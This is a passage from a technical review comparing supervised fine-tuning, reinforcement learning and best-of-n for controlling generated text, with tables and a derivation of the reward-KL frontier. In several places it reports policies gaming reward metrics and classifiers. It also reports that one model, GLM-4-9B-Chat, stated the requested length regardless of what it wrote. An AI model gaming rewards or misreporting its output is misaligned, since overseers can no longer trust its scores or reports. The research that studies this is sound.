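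The KL penalty made the results worse on these tasks because the reference model wrote nonsense. On both CommonGen and ToTTo, the policy also learned to repeat parts of its input. Starting RL from an SFT model solved both problems, because the policy then began by writing real sentences and the penalty kept it near a model that did the same. With this starting point, the experimenters didn't need to deduct reward for repetition.

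By automatic metrics, SFT followed by RL beat SFT alone on six of the seven tasks. On ToTTo, a 220-million-parameter model trained with SFT and then NLPO ranked first on the public leaderboard of the time, above SFT models with 3 billion parameters or more. The exception was DailyDialog, where RL did better when it started from the base model than from the SFT model. Ramamurthy and colleagues attributed this to the SFT model's poor quality on that task.

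Even where combining SFT and RL did better, the gains could be small and uneven. On CommonGen, all six rewards improved ROUGE-2 and the share of concepts included, but only METEOR, another measure of word overlap, raised CIDEr. The other five lowered it, and they included CIDEr itself, whose test score fell from 16.4 to 15.5 when it was optimised after SFT.

### Summaries and human ratings

Ramamurthy and colleagues write that RL tends to do better than SFT on text continuation and summarisation, where the base model is already reasonable. But in their summary table, RL alone does worse than SFT on CNN/Daily Mail summarisation, both on automatic metrics and with human raters. Some of their charts average over all the rewards they tried and others don't, so the result may depend on which runs are counted, but the two statements can't both be true in general. They also class ToTTo as hard to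 exploit in the table, but in the text they name it as one of the two tasks most prone to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task well.

According to the table, RL alone beat SFT on only two of seven tasks, film reviews and dialogue. This is much weaker than the abstract's claim that RL is generally better than supervised methods at matching human preferences. The study mainly supports adding RL after SFT.

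RL did less well with human raters than on the automatic metrics. Across the five tasks they judged, the raters ranked SFT followed by NLPO first. Plain SFT came next, level with or slightly ahead of SFT followed by PPO, and both forms of RL alone ranked lower. On CommonGen, adding RL after SFT improved the automatic scores but not the human ratings. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the policies may have exploited the metrics in ways that only people noticed.

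On film reviews, the raters confirmed the large differences the classifier found, but not the small ones. They rated unpenalised RL as far more positive than SFT and less coherent. They also rated penalised PPO as slightly more positive than SFT, but the gap of 0.15 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Penalised PPO therefore beat SFT on both measures when scored by the classifier and GPT-2, but the ratings don't establish that it did so for readers. The ratings were noisy, with agreement between 0.12 and 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

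The study's significance tests favour SFT followed by RL over SFT alone on rated sentiment, but the p-values for the combined models look wrong. Each model had the same number of ratings, yet a coherence gap of 0.06 between SFT and SFT followed by PPO has a p-value of 0.001, while a gap of 0.14 between PPO and the base model has a p-value of 0.78.

Another experiment on CommonGen tested whether a reward model trained on human choices would work better than the automatic metric METEOR. People compared 417 pairs of sentences, and researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on their choices. In a new round of comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on this reward to one trained on METEOR 682 times to 587 (54%), a small but statistically significant difference.

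### Reference answers as a reward in 2025

SFT and RL normally learn from different data, which makes it hard to tell whether the method or the data explains a difference in results. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) gave both methods the same reference answers. Their SFT models learned to imitate these answers. In the RL runs, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an embedding model turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The reward was the cosine similarity between that vector and the reference answer's vector, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. An answer could therefore score well without using the reference's wording.

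They trained three base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on two instruction datasets, TULU and INFINITY, using 100,000 examples from each. The table shows the runs that used the larger of two embedding models. AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to those of a fixed baseline model, adjusted for length. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

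| Base model and dataset | AlpacaEval: base | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL | IFEval: base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, TULU | 0.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 18.0 | 58.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen-7B, TULU | 9.0 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 42.0 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen-32B, TULU | 6.0 | 14.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 | 49.2 | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| Llama-8B, INFINITY | 0.2 | 14.9 | 10.8 | 30.5 | 18.0 | 46.2 | 17.9 |
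| Qwen-7B, INFINITY | 9.0 | 21.0 | 30.4 | 31.9 | 42.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Qwen-32B, INFINITY | 6.0 | 37.1 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 49.2 | 64.3 | 66.8 |

The 2022 pattern mostly holds on AlpacaEval. RL beat SFT in five of six cases, and SFT followed by RL did best in all six. With the smaller embedding model as the reward, RL also lost to SFT on Qwen-32B with INFINITY, 35.9 to 37.1.

The IFEval results give much weaker support to the abstract's claim of better instruction following. SFT scored higher in four of six cases, by a very large margin on Llama. Llama had the lowest starting score of the base models, 18, and RL either left it unchanged or lowered it. This resembles CommonGen, where RL had too few good attempts to reinforce. The reward may also have contributed, since an answer can be close in meaning to the reference while ignoring an instruction about its form. RL did help after SFT had taught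 the models the basics. On TULU, the combination raised IFEval scores to 65.8 for Llama, 67.5 for Qwen-7B and 81.5 for Qwen-32B, well above SFT alone.

Wang and colleagues also ran 18 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and bias. With the smaller embedding model, RL beat SFT on between 9 and 16 of them, depending on the base model and dataset. On several of these tests, RL won mainly because SFT had made the base model worse. Llama scored 65.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before fine-tuning. SFT on TULU cut this to 57.0, while RL left it at 65.0. Wang and colleagues tuned RL's learning rate for each model family but used a single rate for SFT, ten to thirty times higher than the RL rates. A lower SFT rate might have done less damage, so the size of RL's lead on these tests is uncertain.

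### Small models on three datasets in 2026

Haque and colleagues tested whether adding PPO after SFT helps models of 70 to 410 million parameters, similar in size to those in the 2022 study. They trained five models on each of three datasets: simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) and Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103). They did not run RL from the base model, so their results can't show whether RL alone does better than SFT.

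The experimenters generated the comparisons for the reward model automatically, without human judges. They used an ordinary text as the better of each pair and made the worse one by cutting that text off mid-sentence, shuffling its sentences or replacing it with a text from another prompt. After PPO, they scored both models with the same reward model that PPO had used in training, which should favour PPO.

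Even so, only three of the fifteen combinations improved significantly. On children's stories, the estimated chance that a PPO text would outscore an SFT text was 60% for both Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M. On Wikipedia articles, it was 56.5% for SmolLM2-360M. This last result is marginal, because fifteen tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false positive slightly more than half the time. Pythia-410M got significantly worse on Wikipedia articles, where its PPO texts had an estimated 40% chance of outscoring its SFT texts. The other eleven combinations showed no significant change, and none of the five models gained anything on news.

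These results support only part of the earlier pattern. All the clear gains came from models that were already fluent after SFT, which fits the finding that RL needs a competent starting point. But fluency wasn't enough, because three of the five news models also met the paper's threshold of an SFT perplexity below 20, and PPO did not improve them. Haque and colleagues add a second condition, that the reward must separate good texts from bad ones well enough to guide training. A model that rarely writes broken texts may learn little from a reward built from them.

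A higher reward could also come with less resemblance to the reference text, as in the 2019 summaries. When SmolLM2-360M's reward rose on Wikipedia articles, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap, fell from 0.206 to 0.141. Some of the eleven flat results may reflect too little training, since PPO trained on only about 8,000 generated texts per combination, compared with two million in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

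## How precisely can each method control what the text is like?

A model can earn a high average score and still miss what a particular user asked for, such as a mildly favourable review of about 80 words. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, define control as meeting a stated condition while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. Four tests make this measurable:

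- how often the requested attribute appears
- whether its strength can be adjusted
- whether one text can have several requested attributes at once
- how much fluency and variety the control costs

### How the instruction reaches the model

In SFT, developers control the text through the training data. They can keep only texts with the attribute they want, as in the film-review experiments, or they can label every text and put the label in the prompt. A training prompt might begin "summarize with length 80:" when the reference summary has 80 tokens. SFT reproduces the proportions in its data, so labelling mistakes carry over. If 10% of the texts labelled favourable are actually unfavourable, the model learns to write unfavourable text 10% of the time under that label. Labels allow one trained model to cover many settings, which the user can switch between by changing a word or a number in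 the prompt.

In RL, developers build the attribute into the reward. The attribute's frequency in the data doesn't cap how often the model produces it, so training can push that rate towards 100%, with β limiting how far the policy moves to get there. Changing the attribute's strength usually takes another training run. Developers can also combine the two approaches by putting a target in the prompt and rewarding the model for hitting it.

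### Sentiment

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, compared several methods of making GPT-2 large continue a passage positively or negatively. They took 10,000 openings from web text and sorted them by the tone of what GPT-2 normally writes next. The methods included:

- Prompt-tuning, a form of SFT, freezes the language model and trains only a short run of vectors that precede the prompt, using texts with the target sentiment.
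- DisCup trains similar vectors, but towards a classifier's re-ranking of the candidate next tokens rather than the reference text's actual next token.
- PPO uses one sentiment score for the whole text.
- Quark labels the model's own texts with tokens that stand for their reward level, trains on them, and then asks for the highest level.
- TOLE, the study's own RL method, gives every token a separate reward.

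The first four number columns below give the percentage of continuations with the target sentiment, according to a classifier that wasn't used in training. The last column gives the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

| Method | Negative opening to positive | Neutral to positive | Positive to negative | Neutral to negative | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
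| Prompt-tuning | 40.9 | 78.1 | 49.3 | 73.2 | 39.6 | 0.73 |
| DisCup | 49.9 | 91.6 | 60.8 | 90.6 | 40.5 | 0.75 |
| PPO | 43.1 | 94.1 | 68.1 | 95.0 | 18.3 | 0.71 |
| Quark | 47.3 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 96.7 | 16.9 | 0.75 |
| TOLE | 69.4 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 98.0 | 17.1 | 0.75 |

After neutral openings, all three RL methods succeeded at least 94% of the time. Turning a negative opening positive was much harder. On that task, PPO beat prompt-tuning by only two points and trailed DisCup, while TOLE was far ahead of all three. The fairest comparison is between TOLE and prompt-tuning, because both train only a tiny number of parameters, whereas PPO updated the whole model.

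As with the film reviews, the KL penalty gives RL a built-in advantage in perplexity. Human ratings showed a smaller gap. Five students scored texts from 0 to 10, giving TOLE 8.2 for matching the target sentiment and 7.0 for fluency, against 7.6 and 6.7 for prompt-tuning. The difference was larger for how naturally the continuation followed from the opening, at 6.7 against 5.4. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models pick up unwanted features of their training texts along with the sentiment. Prompt-tuning's output did overlap heavily with its training corpus, with a coverage rate of 63, while no other method in the table exceeded 4.

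The KL coefficient gave some control over the strength of the effect. As the experimenters raised it from 0 to 0.2, fewer texts had the target sentiment and fluency improved. This control is rough because each setting needs its own training run and, as Ziegler and colleagues found, the same coefficient can lead to quite different distances from the base model.

### Why one score per text is a blunt signal

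Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a text earned its reward. For example, in the invented sentence "The plot is thin, but the cast is wonderful," a classifier might put the probability of a positive review at 0.5 before the sentence, 0.2 after "thin", 0.3 after "but" and 0.9 at the end. If the only reward is the final 0.9, and that is well above average, the simplest RL update makes "thin" more likely along with "wonderful". Training eventually corrects this because other reviews containing "thin" get low rewards, but it takes many samples.

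A denser reward uses the changes in the classifier's probability instead. In the example these are −0.3, +0.1 and +0.6. Bayes' rule explains why the changes matter:

P(token | text so far, attribute) = P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text with token) / P(attribute | text so far)

To write text with a given attribute, a model should favour tokens that raise the attribute's probability, however high it already is. TOLE bases each token's reward on the difference between the attribute's probabilities before and after the token, rather than the ratio between them, and uses a function to keep the reward within a fixed range.

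Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tested more cleanly what denser rewards add. They used PPO to make GPT-2 large produce less toxic continuations, of up to 48 tokens, for prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. One reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text, as scored by Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. The other scored each sentence by how much it lowered or raised the toxicity of the text so far. The toxicity column shows the score of the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

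| Training reward | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-2 large) | 0.192 | 9.6 | 0.931 |
| One score per text | 0.130 | 11.8 | 0.926 |
| One score per sentence | 0.081 | 9.8 | 0.932 |

The sentence rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, because the terms in between cancel. For any prompt, that total differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. If later rewards count in full, the same texts therefore score best under both versions, and the improvement comes from assigning credit more precisely. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, though they require more calls to the detector. Because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final score, the experiment doesn't show how much less toxic people would find the texts.

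PPO's value network also assigns credit to individual tokens, but it has to learn how during training, whereas a dense reward provides some of this information from the start. Li and colleagues likewise found that a version of TOLE with whole-text scores learned much more slowly. One weakness of TOLE is that its update weights each token only by its own reward, so "but" earns little credit for the praise it makes possible. PPO also counts the rewards of later sentences towards earlier tokens.

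A model can still exploit the classifier when rewards are dense. When Li and colleagues used the raw token scores, accuracy and variety were lower. To fix this, they sorted the rewards into a few bands and added random noise within each band, so that the policy learned which tokens were clearly better without fitting the classifier's exact scores.

Judgements of a whole text are also hard for a reward model to learn. Wu and colleagues collected human feedback on answers averaging roughly 100 words or less. A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the preferred answer from a pair only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained only to judge which answer left out less information was right 71% of the time.

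### Several attributes at once

For these answers, Wu and colleagues trained three reward models. One checked each part of a sentence for relevance, one checked each sentence for factual errors, and one scored the whole answer for completeness. PPO optimised a weighted sum of the three. The table shows the results of changing only the relevance weight. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of segments that the reward models classified as free of errors.

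| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

A developer can adjust the weight on the relevance reward to trade relevance against completeness, but can't set the two independently. Penalising irrelevance shortens the answer, making it less complete because it leaves out background from the source passages. When the relevance reward was removed, the model copied long stretches of the passages.

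Human judges also found the RL model's answers at the middle setting more factual than those of an SFT model trained on all 3,853 reference answers. They judged the RL model's answers more complete in 22% of comparisons and the SFT model's in 17%, with the rest tied. The RL model was first fine-tuned on 1,000 reference answers, then trained with feedback on another 2,800 questions. Giving that feedback took about 6 minutes per question, while writing a reference answer took about 15.

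Li and colleagues tested combinations more directly by asking for restaurant reviews with a given sentiment, cuisine and tense. They compared TOLE with Prompt-gating, a supervised method that combines separately trained prompts. TOLE first needed SFT on labelled reviews, because the original GPT-2 couldn't write about the requested cuisines.

| Method | Sentiment | Cuisine | Tense | Perplexity | Distinctness |
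|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-gating | 76.9 | 62.7 | 62.2 | 21.9 | 0.45 |
| TOLE, equal weights | 85.1 | 84.7 | 70.8 | 39.1 | 0.51 |
| TOLE, learned weights | 86.3 | 92.7 | 89.5 | 40.8 | 0.51 |

The last row uses a small extra network to set the weight of each attribute's reward at each token. It helped most with tense. In a two-attribute test, average accuracy was 88.8 with learned weights and 86.2 with equal weights. The paper makes the benefit in that test look as large as it was for tense because it lists the equal-weight average as 74.7, but the two accuracies behind that average are 93.7 and 78.7, which give 86.2.

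These separate accuracies don't show how often a review met all three requests. That rate could be anywhere from 68% to 86% for TOLE with learned weights, and from 2% to 62% for Prompt-gating. RL also had worse perplexity this time, and some of its texts were garbled, such as a favourable review of a Mexican restaurant that included the words "your face tremb for making a burrito place".

### Length

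Length is a useful test because a program can measure it exactly. In *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Multiple Control Types*, Jie, Meng and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models to summarise news in more than, less than or exactly a given number of tokens, or between two limits. They first ran SFT with the length instruction in the prompt, then PPO with a penalty of one point for each token by which a summary missed its target. If the instruction is "exactly 100 tokens", an 85-token summary gets a reward of −15. If it is "more than 100", the same summary also gets −15, but any summary longer than 100 tokens gets 0.

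They also tried best-of-n, generating eight summaries and keeping the one with the highest reward. The table shows the average miss in tokens across all four kinds of instruction. NYT is a set of *New York Times* articles.

| Model size and dataset | SFT | SFT, then RL | SFT, best of 8 | SFT, then RL, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, CNN/Daily Mail | 18.2 | 14.3 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| 355M, CNN/Daily Mail | 21.3 | 6.6 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
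| 774M, CNN/Daily Mail | 6.9 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 124M, NYT | 17.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| 355M, NYT | 13.2 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 774M, NYT | 10.6 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

RL reduced the error in every case, but only slightly for the largest model. Choosing the best of eight summaries beat RL alone in five of the six cases. It requires no further training, but the model must write eight summaries for each one used.

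The results for single instructions show why SFT fell short. On CNN/Daily Mail, the smallest SFT model missed "more than" targets by 39.9 tokens on average. The human-written reference summaries, which were written without the instruction, would have missed them by 43.6, so the model had learned almost nothing useful about this instruction. The test targets averaged about 100 tokens, while references in this dataset average 71. In the SFT data, every "more than" target had to be shorter than its reference, so the model was trained on few long summaries. On NYT, where references average 104 tokens, the same kind of model missed by only 2.3.

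RL didn't have this limitation, because the experimenters could pair any article with any target and score whatever the model wrote. It cut the error from 39.9 tokens to 13.8. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.0 to 35.8, partly because a summary much longer than its reference matches it less well. The measured loss of quality is a low estimate, because Jie and colleagues only considered versions of the model that had lost less than one point on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning.

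RL controlled length more precisely when the reward came from an exact rule than when it came from a learned scorer. An earlier version of the work, *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (Jie, Meng and colleagues, 2023), trained the smallest model only on instructions that asked for "exactly" a given length. SFT missed the target by 11.9 tokens, RL with the rule by 7.4, and RL with two different learned scorers by 9.1 and 9.3.

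More recent work supports the explanation that SFT's control depends on the range of its data. *Taming CATS* (2026) fine-tuned newer models to simplify sentences, using control tokens for reading level and length. The models learned to control reading level more consistently than length, because the simplified sentences in many datasets are about as long as the originals. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026), however, rewrites news at four reading levels and concludes that SFT copies surface style, while PPO gives finer control by optimising the readability measure directly. The two findings are compatible if SFT can learn to control an attribute with several levels only when its examples cover those levels well.

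The leading models of early 2025 still had difficulty controlling length. In *LIFEBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models for texts of 16 to 8,192 words. An exact match scores 100, a text 20% too long scores 67, and one 20% too short scores 37. On "equal to" instructions, 23 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4, missing the target by 13% on average. Upper limits were much easier to meet, and 19 models scored above 90 on "at most" instructions. For requested lengths of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40.

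The models had trouble meeting length requirements partly because they miscounted. When Zhang and colleagues asked them how long their texts were, they tended to underestimate texts that ran over a short limit and overestimate texts that fell short of a long one. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested length regardless of how much it had written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason first, could draft a text, count its words and revise it, which helped somewhat with short texts but not with long ones. The benchmark tested fully trained models, so it can't separate the effects of SFT and RL, and these models are now well out of date.

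### Guidance at generation time

Developers can also steer a model while it writes, without training it for the attribute. Older methods apply the Bayes formula directly, using a classifier to adjust the probability of each next token. In Li and colleagues' sentiment test, one such method, FUDGE, matched TOLE's accuracy after neutral openings, reaching 97% and 99%, but its perplexity was 266, compared with 17 for TOLE.

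Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, steer a plan for the whole continuation instead of each token. Their model, STAR-LDM, adds a diffusion component to GPT-2 large. After reading the prompt, it starts from random numbers and refines them in 50 steps into a vector that represents the meaning of the text to come. The language model then writes the text from that vector. To control an attribute, a small classifier nudges the vector z at every step:

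direction of the step = ∇ log p(z) + s · ∇ log p(attribute | z)

The first term pushes towards plausible plans, and the second pushes towards plans with the attribute. Setting s to 0 removes the control, and increasing s strengthens it. The user can change s for each request, whereas changing a reward weight or β requires retraining.

Lovelace and colleagues generated ten continuations for each of 1,000 neutral prompts at a range of values of s, and plotted the attribute against perplexity. At s = 2, positive sentiment scored above 0.95 with little loss of fluency. When they steered towards negative sentiment, almost none of the text was positive, and its perplexity was lower than that of ordinary GPT-2 large. The number of distinct three-word sequences held up even under strong guidance, which suggests that the low perplexity was not due to less varied text. At similar perplexity, STAR-LDM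 also controlled negative sentiment and toxicity better than DExperts, which steers each token with fine-tuned models.

This flexibility takes a lot of compute up front, because the developers had to train the combined model on about 16 billion tokens before they could use guidance. The study also doesn't compare guidance with an RL-trained model. Its perplexities come from Llama-3.2-3B, so comparing them with TOLE's perplexity of 17 can't show whether guidance or RL gives more control for the same loss of fluency.

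## What is the highest reward a model can reach at a given distance from its reference model?

For a given reward function and reference model, the reward-KL frontier is the highest reward a model can reach at each KL divergence from the reference, whatever the method of training or sampling. The frontier follows from the RL objective in a few lines of algebra, and it gives a common standard for comparing RL, SFT and best-of-n.

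### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own texts, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E[log π(y) − log ρ(y) − r(y)/β]

The last two terms inside the brackets are minus the log of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Over all texts, these products don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z, gives a probability distribution:

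π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting π* into the objective gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Maximising the objective therefore means minimising the reverse KL between the policy and π*. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL from π*, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also proves.

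The optimal policy multiplies each text's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the text's reward. Of the two film-review continuations described earlier, the enthusiastic one scored 0.92 and the gloomy one 0.15. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the enthusiastic one over the gloomy one by 2.2 at β = 1 and by about 2,200 at β = 0.1. Two texts with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model.

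Sampling from π* is much harder than writing down its formula. The ideal probability of each next token is

π*(token | text so far) = ρ(token | text so far) × V(text with token) / V(text so far)

where V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish the text. This has the same form as the Bayes formula for steering towards an attribute. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation. RL instead trains a network to approximate π*.

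Rejection sampling draws from π* exactly, without training. The reference model writes a text, and the sampler keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) points out that this becomes wasteful when β is small. At β = 0.1, the sampler keeps a text with a reward 0.5 below the maximum 0.7% of the time.

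### A Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. If the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Penalised RL is then a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution a chosen model can represent.

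For most rewards, the Bayesian interpretation is closer to an analogy, because a reward model's score is not usually the log-probability of an observation. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 also amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that RL is the wrong way to think about fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. This holds even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, yet developers rarely want a model that can write only one text. They argue that the penalised version can be called RL only by redefining the reward as r + β(log ρ − log π), which depends on the policy's own probabilities.

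They support this by comparing methods. Maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degenerate text, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises forward KL to a target distribution and isn't equivalent to RL, gets results comparable to penalised RL. They conclude that penalised RL works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward.

The case against RL without a penalty for distance from the reference model is weaker in practice than in theory, because it concerns the optimum of the objective and training can stop well before reaching it. Many RL systems for reasoning omit the penalty, although models trained with yes-or-no rewards often come to produce less varied text.

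The Bayesian view doesn't change the training algorithm, since the objective is the same. It is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. If a model writes bad text, the target may be wrong, or the model may have failed to match it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) presents penalised RL as one case of distribution matching, which also allows other targets and divergences.

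### The shape of the frontier

Each value of β gives one optimal policy, and so one point on a plot of reward against KL. Suppose another model q has the same expected reward as π*. Subtracting the objective for one from the objective for the other gives

KL(q ‖ ρ) = KL(π* ‖ ρ) + KL(q ‖ π*)

So q is at least as far from the reference model as π* is, and the excess is the KL between q and π*.

The frontier has slope β at π*, the optimum for that β. On the plot, all points with the same value of reward − β · KL lie on a straight line of slope β. The line through π* touches the frontier without crossing it, because no other policy has a higher value. Lowering β moves the optimum to the right, where the frontier is flatter, so the frontier is concave and each extra nat adds less reward than the one before. At β = 0.1, a further 0.01 nats raises the best possible reward by about 0.001.

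The curve has a simple formula if the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

highest gain in reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

If rewards under the reference model are roughly normal, raising the average reward by one standard deviation requires a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats, two requires 2 nats, and three requires 4.5. The highest reachable reward would then grow roughly with the square root of KL. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern during RL training in 2022, and Korbak and colleagues list it as unexplained. The match doesn't show that those training runs reached the highest reward possible at their KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound of the same square-root form for best-of-n.

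A model close to the frontier is not necessarily close to the optimal policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that if a model's KL from the reference model is no larger than the optimal policy's, and its reward is within ε of the optimal policy's, then the KL between the two is at most ε/β. For a reward shortfall of 0.01, this bound is 0.02 nats at β = 0.5 but 1 nat at β = 0.01. Models on the flat part of the curve, where β is small, can therefore have nearly the same reward and KL but write quite different texts.

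### Yes-or-no rewards

When the reward is 1 for texts that pass a check and 0 for the rest, π* multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor. Only the split between passing and failing texts changes. If the reference model succeeds at rate a, the KL needed for success rate s is the divergence between two biased coins:

KL = s · log(s/a) + (1 − s) · log[(1 − s)/(1 − a)]

Dymetman also gives the β that produces each success rate:

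1/β = log[s/(1 − s)] − log[a/(1 − a)]

The table applies both formulas to a reference model that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds a tenth of the time.

| Target success rate | KL from 50% | β | KL from 10% | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.91 | 1.19 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 0.22 | 2.22 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.69 | approaches 0 | 2.30 | approaches 0 |

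From a 50% start, raising the success rate from 90% to 100% adds 0.33 nats of KL, nearly as much as raising it from 50% to 90%. The curve ends at the filtered model, whose KL is −log a, or 4.6 nats from a 1% start. The lopsided model in the earlier five-output example shows that a model can be far below the frontier. It succeeds 98% of the time at a KL of 1.22 nats, when 0.60 would have been enough.

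The same β can produce very different success rates on different prompts. A β that raises the success rate from 10% to 90% on one prompt raises it from 50% to 98.8% on another. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target success rate, estimating the base model's rate from a batch of its samples, and calculating β from the two rates.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n also reweights the reference model's texts. Suppose that no two texts have the same reward and that each text is individually very unlikely. If a text's reward is higher than that of a fraction u of the reference model's output, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n · uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, the very best text becomes four times as likely and a median one half as likely. Averaging the log of this factor over the selected texts gives

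KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Under the same assumptions, the selected text beats a fresh sample from the reference model with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 texts is equally likely to be the best.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compared best-of-n with the optimal policy for this win rate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analysed a third method, which keeps sampling until a text's reward reaches a threshold. The table uses formulas from both papers to show the KL each method needs for the same win rate.

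| n | Win rate | KL: optimal policy | KL: best-of-n | KL: threshold | Average samples for threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.83 | 1.84 | 2.14 | 8.5 |

Best-of-n sampling gets almost the highest reward possible at a given KL from the reference model. Accepting any text above a reward threshold takes about half as many samples to reach the same average reward, but results in a higher KL, because a text that barely passes is as likely to be kept as an excellent one.

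Best-of-n is slightly further from optimal when the goal is a high average reward rather than a high win rate. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, while the largest possible increase at the same KL is 1.92. Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant in which the number of samples is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. With uniformly distributed rewards, its KL is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same reward.

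Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n, though many papers have treated it as the exact value. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n samples are bad, so it returns the good one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and its KL cannot exceed log 2. For n = 4, the true KL is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. For n = 100, the true KL is 0.69 and the formula gives 3.62.

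The formula is accurate when the n samples are unlikely to include the same text twice. It can be far too high for prompts with only a few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", and Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap there with about 20 samples from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The formula can also be too high when rewards are tied. Under a yes-or-no check with ties broken at random, best-of-n keeps the passing texts in the same proportions as the reference model, so it lies exactly on the frontier, at a lower KL than the formula gives. Published curves that use the formula therefore never make best-of-n look better than it is, and sometimes make it look worse.

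Yang and colleagues explain why best-of-n and penalised RL can give such similar results. They show that the two methods become equivalent for very long texts if the model draws each token independently and each token adds a fixed amount to the reward. Real language models meet neither condition. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models in which earlier tokens affect later ones. The proof shows that the KL per token between the two methods goes to zero as texts get longer, but the KL for a whole text need not go to zero.

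The main limitation of best-of-n is that the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with KL. At 0.1 nats per token, a 48-token continuation would take about 330 samples, and a 500-token text about 10²². RL does its extra computation during training and then generates only one text per request, so it can reach distances that would require too many samples with best-of-n.

### SFT on filtered samples

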